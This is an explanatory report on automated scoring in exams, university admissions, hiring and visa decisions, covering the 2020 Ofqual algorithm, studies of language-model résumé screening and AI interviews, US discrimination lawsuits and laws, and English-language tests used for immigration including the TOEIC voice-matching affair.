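Strong pupils in large classes at schools with weak or improving records had the most to lose. Overall, results still rose from 2019. The share of grades at A or above went up by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes probably explain part of the difference. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against demographic groups. That may well be true, but individual pupils could still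 have received lower grades than they deserved.

Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a set of correspondence released under freedom of information rules, includes a message warning Ofqual before results day that the system would judge students on their schools' past results "and not on individual merit".

Pupils received their grades on 13 August. Two days later Ofqual published criteria for appeals based on mock exams, but quickly withdrew them, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. On 17 August the government abandoned the algorithm, conceding in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* that it had produced "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". Pupils got the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). At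 a September hearing published by UK Parliament, Ofqual accepted that people had not found the grades fair enough, but maintained that the algorithm had made them fairer.

The failure in this case came from treating an accurate prediction about a group as a fact about each member. An admissions office could make the same mistake if it scored applicants with a model that used their school's past results. The case is no evidence that computers mark exams badly, because nobody sat an exam. If anything, it is an argument for exams, which would have given Leila a chance to show that she was better than her school's record.

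The teachers' grades were too generous on average and inconsistent between schools. No fair way of grading was available once the exams were cancelled, but the algorithm was most unfair to students who could do nothing about it.

### AI scoring of application essays

Some American universities use AI to score applicants' personal essays. Until 2025, two people at Virginia Tech scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and a language model now score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. The university uses the model's score only to confirm the human one, and staff make every admissions decision. The university had received a record 57,622 applications for the previous year and wanted to give decisions sooner without raising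 its fees.

Suppose a reader and the model both give an essay 6, and a second reader would have given it 9. Under the old rule, a three-point gap between the two readers would not have led to another reading, but the 9 would have been on file. Now nobody else reads the essay. The tighter limit helps when the model disagrees with a careless reader, but not when both undervalue the same kind of essay. If the model pulls marks towards the middle, as language models did with the psychology assignments, the strongest and weakest essays will go to a second reader most often, which would be a fairly good use of the staff's time.

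Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but its FAQs give no figures for either. Applicants therefore cannot tell how often the model's scores differ from human readers' scores, or whose essays are affected. Juan Espinoza, who is in charge of enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Fortune (2025) that other colleges are waiting to see how people react.

The University of North Carolina uses AI programs that, according to its website, provide "data points" about an applicant's essay and school transcript, while trained staff evaluate every application. Fortune cites a student newspaper's report that the programs assess grammar and writing style. Staff may already know the programs' results when they read an application, whereas a second reader who had not seen them would give an independent opinion.

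Researchers have also tried to score personal qualities. The University of Colorado Boulder describes a project that used 150-word essays applicants wrote in 2008 and 2009 about their activities or jobs. Admissions officers rated a sample for seven traits, including intrinsic motivation and willingness to help others, and the team used such ratings to train an AI. The AI learns to detect what admissions officers take to be signs of a trait, and those signs may partly reflect a talent for writing about oneself. The essays were also written before chatbots existed, so a model that worked well on them would need testing again on today's essays. An applicant can now ask a chatbot to add the signs of motivation that the model scores highly.

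## Using scores to select job applicants

An employer may receive thousands of applications for one vacancy, so software often scores applicants several times before a manager meets any of them. It may rank résumés, mark an online test and score a recorded interview. Errors accumulate across these stages. If each of three stages wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the suitable people who reach it, and the errors are unrelated, 27 per cent of suitable applicants never meet the manager (1 − 0.9³). Job applicants often don't know that they have been scored, whereas people who take a language test see their score.

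### Ranking résumés

A résumé ranker compares an application with the job advertisement. Simple programs count matching keywords, while newer ones use a language model to judge, for example, whether five years of running a restaurant counts as management experience.

A ranking can remove people even if the employer sets no cut score. If 2,000 people apply and the recruiter has time to read only the 100 top-ranked résumés, the other 1,900 applicants have no chance. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) received 34,493 applications for one junior programming job they advertised, and considered it unavoidable that recruiters would use some such shortcut to filter them.

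*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can pick the better of two résumés built for the same job. The pairs covered 186 real job advertisements, and one résumé in each pair had one, two or three more of the relevant qualifications than the other. The models could also decline to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better résumé in about 99 per cent of pairs that differed by three qualifications and 90 per cent of those that differed by one. For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, the figures were about 92 and 55 per cent.

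In most of the mistakes, the model chose neither résumé, which does little harm if a person then looks at both. But software that must rank every applicant has to break ties. When two résumés were equally good, most of the models chose one more than 10 per cent of the time, sometimes citing "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. Newer models probably do better on these pairs, but accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the researchers used real, anonymised résumés from an internet forum.

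How an employer asks a model for its judgement also affects the result. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for the verdict in six forms. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a simple pass or fail. When the models compared two résumés side by side, their choice depended partly on which one came first. An employer can easily check for this by running each comparison in both orders. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that small open models that were better at recognising the stronger candidate could still change their decision when only the résumé's presentation changed.

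*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. The models were asked whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended calling applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at large American companies. Every model released since 2024 showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Most of the newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex.

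Castleman and colleagues likewise found that some models favoured women and Black applicants when choosing between equally qualified candidates, while Roy and colleagues found little or no effect of names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. The assumption that language models mark down Black applicants because of their names is therefore out of date, but a particular model may still not be neutral, since the direction of the gap has changed from one version to the next. Bias can also come from other parts of a résumé. ChatGPT, for example, gave lower rankings to résumés with disability-related honours.

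None of these experiments followed anyone into a job. Aka and colleagues cite a field experiment by the economist Bo Cowgill in which a machine-learning screener selected better candidates than human reviewers did, and chose more people with unconventional backgrounds for interviews. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found a weaker result in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, when they ran a widely used commercial résumé scorer on real applicants for technology jobs. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher were 4.3 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role a year later, but the scores explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in this outcome.

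Some researchers compare a program's ratings with those of recruiters. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a study of 736 real applicants in which GPT-4's ratings correlated only weakly with recruiters' ratings. An employer therefore can't expect the same shortlist from GPT-4 as from recruiters, but the correlation doesn't show which shortlist would be better.

### Ability tests, personality questionnaires, games and coding tests

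An online ability test usually has an answer key and a time limit, and the software compares each applicant's total with those of earlier test takers. The employer may reject everyone below, say, the 30th percentile. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, but most people can guess which answers an employer would like. Applicants say how far they agree with statements such as "I finish what I start", and the software adds up points for traits such as conscientiousness.

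Games record behaviour, such as how fast a player reacts or how much pretend money they will risk. The vendor must then turn those measurements into a judgement about whether the player suits a job. Pymetrics, the platform whose pooled audits missed racial gaps, did this by comparing applicants with an employer's successful staff. A model trained this way may learn traits that the current staff share but that have little to do with why they are good at their work.

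In a coding test, the software runs the applicant's program on a set of inputs and counts how many outputs are correct. This directly measures whether the code works, but not whether a colleague could maintain it. Language models can now solve many such exercises, so an employer that doesn't supervise the test may learn little about the applicant.

Industrial psychologists have studied the older kinds of test for decades. A 2022 meta-analysis led by Paul Sackett estimated the average correlation with job performance at .31 for ability tests, .33 for samples of the work itself, .19 for conscientiousness and .42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions. With a correlation of .31, someone in the top half of the scores has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the top half for performance. These averages cover whole categories of test and are weak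 evidence about any particular product, so vendors, especially those selling game-based tests, should have to produce their own evidence.

Simple computer-scored tests have also done fairly well in real workplaces. Aka and colleagues cite research in which managers who overrode a job test hired people who left sooner than those the test would have selected. They also cite a study by David Autor and David Scarborough that found no evidence that standardised tests harm minority applicants. How long someone stays in a job is a narrow measure of success, but the first result still gives employers reason to doubt that a manager's instinct will correct a test's mistakes.

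### Recorded interviews

In a recorded interview, the applicant answers fixed questions on a website with no interviewer present. Avery and colleagues tested both the format and the scoring. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. In the comparison group, 85 per cent clicked a link to say they were still interested. Forty per cent of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68 per cent of the 94 people invited to a live online interview.

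The live interview is a fairer comparison than the link, because clicking a link takes far less effort than an interview. Strong applicants dropped out too. Among those with the top 10 per cent of résumé scores, 92 per cent clicked the link and 44 per cent completed the recorded interview. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. Telling applicants that AI would score the interview made no significant difference, so the recorded format seems to deter people more than the AI scoring does.

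The platform's scoring program transcribes the answers and ignores faces and voices. Its developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated. The program and four professional recruiters each scored the 1,019 completed interviews, and the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later.

| | Program's scores | Recruiters' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Men among the top 25% | 48% | 63% |
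| Under-represented minorities among the top 25% | 37% | 30% |
| Extra chance of a new job or role for each standard deviation in score | 7.2 points | 3.9 points |
| Extra chance of a senior post for each standard deviation in score | 6.1 points | No significant link |

Men made up 59 per cent of the people who completed the interview. The program therefore shortlisted men at about 0.64 times the rate for women, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The recruiters shortlisted women at about 0.85 times the rate for men, which would meet it. The women may have given better answers, so the program's lower rate for men does not show that it was unfair to them. The link with later jobs gives some support to the program's ranking.

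That link is real but modest. The program's scores explained 2 per cent of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6 per cent. With both scores in the same analysis, the gap between them was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The result for senior posts was clearer, but the researchers had not listed that outcome in their plan. Finding a job also doesn't show that someone will do it well. If other employers score interviews with similar software, the program may partly be predicting the scores that software gives.

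The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated at more than .80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with about .5 for the program. This suggests that first impressions influenced the recruiters' later scores. Their scores also drifted over the working day.

### Interviews led by an AI

An AI can now also ask the interview questions and respond to the answers. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report the largest experiment so far, run with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI only conducted interviews, and a human recruiter made every decision after reviewing the interview and a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

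Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73 per cent received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a human. That is 12 per cent more offers, or about one extra for every 100 applicants. The applicants assigned to the AI were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about 60 per cent of the company's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct lower-quality interviews.

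Recruiters do not seem to have made more offers simply because they had become more lenient. Leniency should have made the extra hires worse, but people who accepted an offer after an AI interview were 6 per cent more likely to be in the job a month later. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no fall in the productivity of the people hired. They attribute the gain to interviews that were more consistent and drew out more relevant information.

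When given a choice, 78 per cent of applicants chose the AI interviewer, and reports of sex discrimination were lower with it (3.3 per cent against 6.0). However, 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7 per cent of interviews. The results come from one company and one kind of entry-level job. The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

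Aka and colleagues studied an AI system that interviews each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, rates each skill on a four-point scale and gives an overall score out of 100. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technology jobs completed the interview. Some recruiters saw the AI's report, while others saw only the résumé and a résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiter had chosen them, and passed 46 per cent of those chosen with the report and 29 per cent of the others.

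The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 34, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing. In the second experiment, with the 34,493 applications, the difference was 20 points, with an interval of about −3 to 43. Together, the two results make a real benefit fairly likely. This may be partly because the interview checks what applicants write about themselves. In the second experiment, about 21 per cent of those who completed the interview listed a required skill on their résumé but, in the AI's assessment, showed no proficiency in it. A human expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96 per cent of the AI's judgements on whether an applicant had shown a skill.

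Passing a manager's interview is not a measure of job performance, and two of the researchers work for micro1, the company that sells the system. The automated interview also burdens applicants. Three quarters of them never completed it, and the 1,108 who did in the first experiment spent roughly 650 hours on it in total, for four advertised positions.

The case for using AI in interviews is therefore stronger than the case for letting it choose applicants. In both experiments, people still made the choice, but with better information than they would otherwise have had. Whether they would notice a misleading score is a separate question.

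### What US discrimination law asks

Three federal laws cover most disputes about hiring scores in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and separate laws protect disabled people and workers aged 40 or over. An applicant can claim disparate treatment, meaning that the employer treated them worse because of one of these characteristics. They can also claim disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

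Disparate impact matters most for automated scoring because a program can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. An employer whose test rejects far more women than men is in a much better legal position if it can show that the scores predict job performance.

The federal government has turned against this doctrine. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in a memorandum on 9 June 2026 that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, conflict with that law. On 17 September, the attorneys general of 14 states replied that disparate-impact claims remain valid under federal and state law. The memorandum can discourage federal agencies from bringing cases, but it cannot repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title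 VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue on their own behalf.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleged that companies using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim.

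Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Lin let most of the newer claims proceed. She held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which may reflect an illness. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

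Workday replied that the claims are false, that its technology assesses only qualifications, and that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". The last point may be literally true, but a ranking can still determine who is rejected. If a recruiter reads only the top 100 of 2,000 ranked applicants, a person decides whom to hire, but the ranking has already ruled out the other 1,900. The court has not yet resolved the factual question of how much Workday's features influenced recruiters.

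*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that Black applicants were seeking permission in September 2026 to sue Workday as a class. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Workday argues that the case involves three different features, built by two companies, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people. It adds that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

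This is a serious argument against assuming that an algorithm made every rejection. Sellers cites court filings for the figure of about 1.1 billion applications rejected through Workday's software, but that figure does not show how many of them an AI had scored. However, applicants cannot normally find out whether they were scored, so their own accounts could hardly settle the matter. A better test would compare rejection rates by age and race for similar jobs with and without the features, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

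### The complaints about Eightfold and HireVue

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs allege, according to Mills, that Eightfold gathers data on applicants, including from social media, and gives employers a score for how likely each is to suit the job. They argue that this makes the scores consumer reports, the legal category that includes credit reports and background checks. They do not have to prove discrimination. Eightfold has denied that it collects data from social media.

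If the court agrees with the plaintiffs, applicants would gain rights that discrimination law does not give them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people can see what a reporting company holds about them and dispute mistakes, and an employer must give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. Someone whose score was low because the software had misread a job title could have the mistake corrected, whatever group they belonged to. But the right to correct facts might not let applicants challenge the formula that turned those facts into a score.

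In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and other groups filed a complaint with state and federal authorities on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit. She had applied for a promotion that required a video interview on HireVue's platform. The groups allege that Intuit refused her request for human captioning, rejected her and sent feedback advising her to "practice active listening". HireVue called the complaint baseless and said that Intuit had not used its AI scoring in that interview. If that is right, the case isn't an example of biased scoring, but an employer still has to make an interview accessible, whether a person or software scores it.

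### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has allowed employers to use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Before using a tool, employers must also publish a summary of the audit results, give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

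For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule, comparing each group with the most selected one. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants:

impact ratio = share of the group above the median / share of the highest-scoring group above the median

The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

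An impact ratio based on how many people in each group score above the median can miss differences in who gets selected. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and 500 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them are from group A, then 8 per cent of group A and 2 per cent of group B get an interview, which gives an impact ratio of 0.25.

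The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require an audit for age or disability, two of the main issues in the Workday case. An overall figure can also hide differences between smaller groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service, which found equal results overall but gaps by age, by salary and for combinations of characteristics.

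Few employers appear to have complied. Researchers led by Cornell University looked at the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 and found 18 audits and 13 notices. This is partly because the rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters give the score less weight than that, and publish nothing. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or is exempt from it.

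Enforcement was weak too. Mills reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's approach "ineffective", citing misdirected complaints and superficial reviews. Since January 2026 the city has opened investigations on its own initiative and issued its first substantial fines. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Opening investigations this way is sensible, because a system that relies on complaints will not work when applicants do not know that software has scored them.

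### State rules on hiring

Illinois has gone further than New York City by prohibiting employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it. This ban took effect in January 2026 as part of the state's human rights law, which now also requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring. An older Illinois law requires an applicant's consent before AI analyses a video interview.

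California's employment discrimination rules have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the related records for four years, which could help applicants who need to show what a program did. Whether an employer tested for bias can count for or against it in a discrimination case.

Connecticut's law took effect on 1 October 2026. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that it prevents employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, so an employer cannot escape liability by saying that the software made the choice.

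Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covers AI in hiring and other important decisions. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they argued over its contents. Employers that recruit there should check which version now applies.

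## Using scores to grant or refuse visas

Immigration rules usually set the score a visa applicant needs and the consequence of missing it. A visa officer who doubts a score can therefore seldom disregard it, while an employer with the same doubt can still interview the applicant.

### Fixed minimums and points

The UK's Skilled Worker visa is nominally points-based, but its English requirement is in practice a fixed minimum. An applicant needs 70 points, including a compulsory 10 for English that a higher salary cannot replace. An applicant at C2 gets the same 10 points as one at B2.

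Australia and Canada set a minimum for their main skilled visas and then award points for doing better. In the table, the UK row gives the minimum for new applicants since 8 January 2026, when it rose from B1. The other two rows give the rules in 2025, with the Canadian figures for an applicant without a partner:

| Visa | Minimum | What a higher score adds |
|---|---|---|
| UK Skilled Worker | B2 in every skill | Nothing |
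| Australian points-tested skilled visas | IELTS 6 in every skill | 10 points for 7 in every skill, 20 for 8 in every skill |
| Canadian Federal Skilled Worker | IELTS 6 in every skill | Up to 34 points per skill, and more in combination with education and work experience |

A points system has several cut scores, whereas a fixed minimum has one. In Australia's system, an applicant with IELTS scores of 8 in three skills and 7.5 in the fourth gets 10 points, the same as someone with 7 in all four. Suppose an applicant to Canada has a master's degree, three years of work abroad and IELTS scores of 8 in listening and 7 in everything else. If her writing score drops to 6.5, she loses 58 points, made up of 8 for writing, 25 for the combination of language and education, and 25 for the combination of language and work experience. Canada invites the highest-ranked candidates to apply, so whether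 those points matter depends on who else is in the pool.

Governments also change the scores they require. According to Tapp's *Visas* (2026), the UK's higher English requirement will apply from 26 March 2027 to people seeking settlement on the basis of family life. A House of Lords committee wrote to the Home Secretary on 3 December 2026 about migrants who do not know how and when the new settlement system will affect them (Justice and Home Affairs Committee, *Earned Settlement*, 2026).

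### What an officer can do about a near miss

Officers in all three countries can do very little for a skilled worker who narrowly misses the minimum score. Canada's regulations treat the result of an approved test as conclusive evidence of the applicant's language ability, so an officer must use the certificate even after a fluent conversation with her. Australian law specifies the scores, and officers cannot lower them. In the UK, the Court of Appeal held in *Miah* (2012), a case about length of residence, that immigration law has no "near-miss" principle, so an applicant who falls slightly short of a rule has failed to meet it.

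UK officers have more discretion over family visas. They can exempt an applicant whose disability or exceptional circumstances prevent them from meeting the English requirement, and they must consider whether a refusal would breach the right to family life. These provisions help people who cannot reasonably take or pass a test, but they don't address inaccurate scores. An engineer who scored half a band too low because of a marking error has to resit.

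Officers who could overlook a near miss might do so more often for applicants whose accents or nationalities they liked, which is a good reason to deny them this discretion. But a rule that removes the officer's judgement makes the decision depend entirely on the test, and the officer has no way to notice when the test is wrong.

### The Irish vet and the speaking test

In August 2017 the Guardian reported the case of Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet and native English speaker with two university degrees who wanted to stay in Australia. She took the English test PTE Academic, which Pearson's software marked at the time without routine human review. She did well in the other parts but scored 74 out of 90 for speaking, below the 79 she needed. She turned to a more expensive partner visa.

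Pearson denied that anything was wrong with the test or its scoring program, and said the immigration department sets a very high bar for people who want permanent residence.

Pearson was right that the government had set the required score. At the time, applicants needed 50 in each skill for "competent" English, 65 for "proficient" and 79 for "superior", which earned 20 points. Kennedy's 74 for speaking was above the mark for "proficient", so she had not failed in the ordinary sense. But Pearson's reply did not establish whether 74 was a fair mark for her speech. Independent examiners could have scored her recordings without knowing the machine's result, and Pearson could have published how often native speakers score below 79.

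A single case is weak evidence that the program was faulty, because native speakers can also lose marks by hesitating over an unfamiliar task or misunderstanding the format. It is better evidence about the test's validity. A government that wants to know whether a vet can talk to her clients learns little from a test that places an Irish graduate below its top category.

Australia has since revised its score tables. From August 2025, "superior" English required 88 for speaking and 70 for reading on PTE Academic, instead of 79 for both. The change was meant to match the other approved tests more closely. Under the new table, Kennedy's 74 would have fallen just short of "proficient" as well as "superior", so officials could interpret the score for the same recording quite differently depending on the year.

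### The TOEIC affair

The largest British dispute over a language test was about cheating, and the disputed computer output was a voice match. In February 2014 the BBC's *Panorama* filmed fraud at a London centre for the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), an ETS test that the Home Office accepted for student visas. Stand-ins took the speaking test for paying candidates, and in another session an invigilator read out the answers to the multiple-choice questions.

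ETS later used software to compare voices in recordings of speaking tests taken in the UK between 2011 and 2014. The software looked for the same voice under several names, a sign that a professional stand-in had taken the tests. Two trained listeners then checked each suggested match separately, and ETS called the results "invalid" only if both agreed. It called a result "questionable" if there was no confirmed voice match but there were other signs of irregularity, such as a test centre with many invalid results.

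The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, investigated in 2019. It reported these results for about 58,000 tests:

| ETS's verdict | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | About 34,000 | 58% |
| Questionable | More than 22,000 | 39% |
| No evidence of cheating | About 2,000 | 3% |

When ETS found that 97 per cent of tests were suspect, the Home Office should have asked how ETS had reached such a high figure. The auditors found that the department lacked the expertise to validate the results and did not get an expert opinion on the voice evidence before it started cancelling visas. People with questionable results usually had a chance to take another test or attend an interview, but those with invalid results generally did not. Migrant Voice's *Public Accounts Committee report should shame Government* puts the number of people removed from the UK at nearly 2,500. The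 auditors counted about 7,200 more who left after learning they were under suspicion.

#### How many were innocent

Nobody knows how many people were wrongly accused of fraud. Peter French, a forensic speech expert whom the Home Office consulted in 2016, estimated that the process had wrongly matched well under 1 per cent of voices. If the error rate had been as high as 1 per cent across all 58,000 tests, about 580 people would have been wrongly flagged. The great majority of the "invalid" findings would still have been correct, but hundreds of students would have been accused of fraud for tests they had taken honestly.

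French's estimate depended on the information ETS had supplied, and it covered only mistakes in matching voices. The listeners could correctly hear the same voice in two recordings even if ETS had filed one of them under the wrong candidate. Comparing the voices more carefully would not reveal that error. Someone would have to trace each file from the test room to the database.

By March 2019, people had brought about 12,500 appeals and won about 3,600, or 29 per cent. The share of the accused who were innocent cannot be worked out from these figures. Some people won on human rights grounds without being found innocent, and the Home Office did not track why appeals succeeded. Many innocent people may never have appealed, because they had left the country or could not afford a lawyer.

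In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Upper Tribunal found many weaknesses in the Home Office's general evidence of cheating but held, narrowly, that it was enough to require an answer from the accused. It then believed both men's accounts and allowed their appeals. By 2022 the Home Office had more expert evidence, and in *DK and RK* the Upper Tribunal found it amply sufficient to require such an answer. The tribunal also rejected the argument that ETS had probably mixed up the recordings. That judgment supports the Home Office's claim that the cheating was widespread and its evidence sound. But it came eight years after the first visas were cancelled, and the better evidence available in 2022 cannot justify decisions that officials made without it in 2014.

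#### Seeing the evidence

Accused students had great difficulty answering the charge. The Home Office typically produced a line from an ETS spreadsheet with a name, a test date and the word "invalid". At first, students struggled to get the test recordings from ETS. Many could appeal only after leaving the country, until the Court of Appeal ruled in 2017 that an appeal from abroad was inadequate for people who needed to give evidence in person.

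Even the recording might not help a student who heard a stranger's voice on it. The Home Office could say that the stranger had taken the test in the student's place, the student could say that ETS had sent the wrong file, and the recording would fit both explanations equally well. A student who had taken the test honestly in 2012 then had to prove it with whatever evidence remained, such as travel records, coursework in English or a memory of the room.

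Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in 2019 that the Home Office had rushed to accuse students of cheating without checking whether the evidence was reliable. PoliticsHome's *Home Office slammed over 'staggering' rush to accuse international students of cheating* reports that the committee blamed "systemic failure by a private company" for the harm and compared the affair to the Windrush scandal, in which the department wrongly treated long-settled Caribbean migrants as illegal immigrants.

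### Buying a test

The Home Office wants to replace the approved commercial tests with its own Home Office English Language Test (HOELT), which a contractor would build and run. The department first planned to hold it in test centres. According to The PIE News (2025), its August 2024 tender described on-site invigilators and identity checks, and the contract's initial value of £1.13 billion was later cut to £680 million.

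The Home Office's current tender notice, published on 7 January 2026, asks for a "fully remote" service. Applicants would take the test wherever they choose, as long as they meet the security conditions, and bidders may propose exceptions for countries where legal or technical obstacles prevent remote testing. One version would test speaking and listening, and the other would also test reading and writing. The £680 million estimate excludes VAT.

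The notice also gives the weight of each criterion for choosing the winner:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Price | 40% |
| Identity verification, integrity and security (4% each) | 12% |
| Social value | 10% |
| Implementation | 6% |
| The English test | 4% |
| Test delivery | 4% |
| Marking and results | 3% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1% |
| Eleven other questions, from audits to fee handling | 20% |

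The questions about the English test, marking and AI together carry 8 per cent. Social value, which covers wider benefits such as local jobs, carries 10 per cent. The department chose the other figures but had little choice about the one for social value, because government policy usually requires at least 10 per cent.

A bidder that gets 10 out of 10 for marking and results earns 1.5 points out of 100 more than one that gets 5. If price marks fell in proportion to the cheapest bid, a bidder could lose those 1.5 points by charging about 4 per cent more. The actual formula combines quality and price differently, and bidders see it only after signing a confidentiality agreement, so this example gives only a rough idea of how little a bidder gains by spending money on more accurate marking.

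The weights are less alarming if the minimum standards are strict. The notice provides for minimum scores on "critical questions", and a bidder who falls below one cannot make up for it with a low price. Whether marking is a critical question is not public. The Home Office could address much of the concern by publishing the accuracy it will require, especially the standard error at B1 and B2, the levels at which most visa decisions will be made. It would also need to require prompt reports of faults such as the one in IELTS's automatic marking, because applicants will have no alternative to a single national test.

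The notice gave 16 November 2026 as the estimated date of the award decision. PrepEx's *Who will win the £816 million HOELT contract?* (2026) checked the public record on 26 November and found that no supplier had been named. It reports that the minister Lord Collins told peers a day earlier that officials were still examining how bidders would verify the identity of people taking the test remotely. Several large providers were still competing in June. Duolingo has welcomed the remote design, but neither the company nor the Home Office has confirmed that Duolingo made a final offer. The government expects the test to start in late 2027 or early 2028.

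### Whether a remote test can be secure

IELTS (2026) announced its partners' withdrawal from the bidding on 17 March 2026, citing its standards on security, quality and integrity. A spokesperson said in Times Higher Education's *IELTS pulls Home Office bid over remote testing security fears* (2026) that the plan relied on "unproven technologies and practices". The partners want in-person supervision with additional digital checks. They said they would reconsider if the Home Office changed the scope.

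They also have money at stake, because IELTS runs a worldwide network of test centres and a contract for remote testing would remove that advantage. Their objection still deserves an answer on its merits, since they gave up the chance to bid for a very large contract.

Times Higher Education's *Remote English language testing 'not yet fit for purpose'* (2026) describes a report by Cambridge English, one of the partners, on the risks of remote testing. A stand-in may take the test, a helper may sit out of the camera's view, or a candidate may wear a hidden device. Software can put one person's face on another's video, and criminals can collect and sell the questions. The report warned that automated security checks may be biased against some groups and that remote tests favour people who are comfortable with computers. It recommended keeping test centres as the preferred method for now.

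In *Britain should not gamble its borders on at home English tests*, the Conservative MP Stephenson (2026) notes that Australia and Canada have rejected fully remote English tests for immigration. Stephenson adds that the professional accounting body ACCA and the organisation behind the American law school admission test have moved away from remote exams because of cheating. The decisions by these two organisations are the better evidence, because both had run remote exams themselves and had reason to want them to work. Stephenson's claim that cheating is "many times" easier in a remote test comes from unnamed industry experts, some of whom may work for companies that run test centres.

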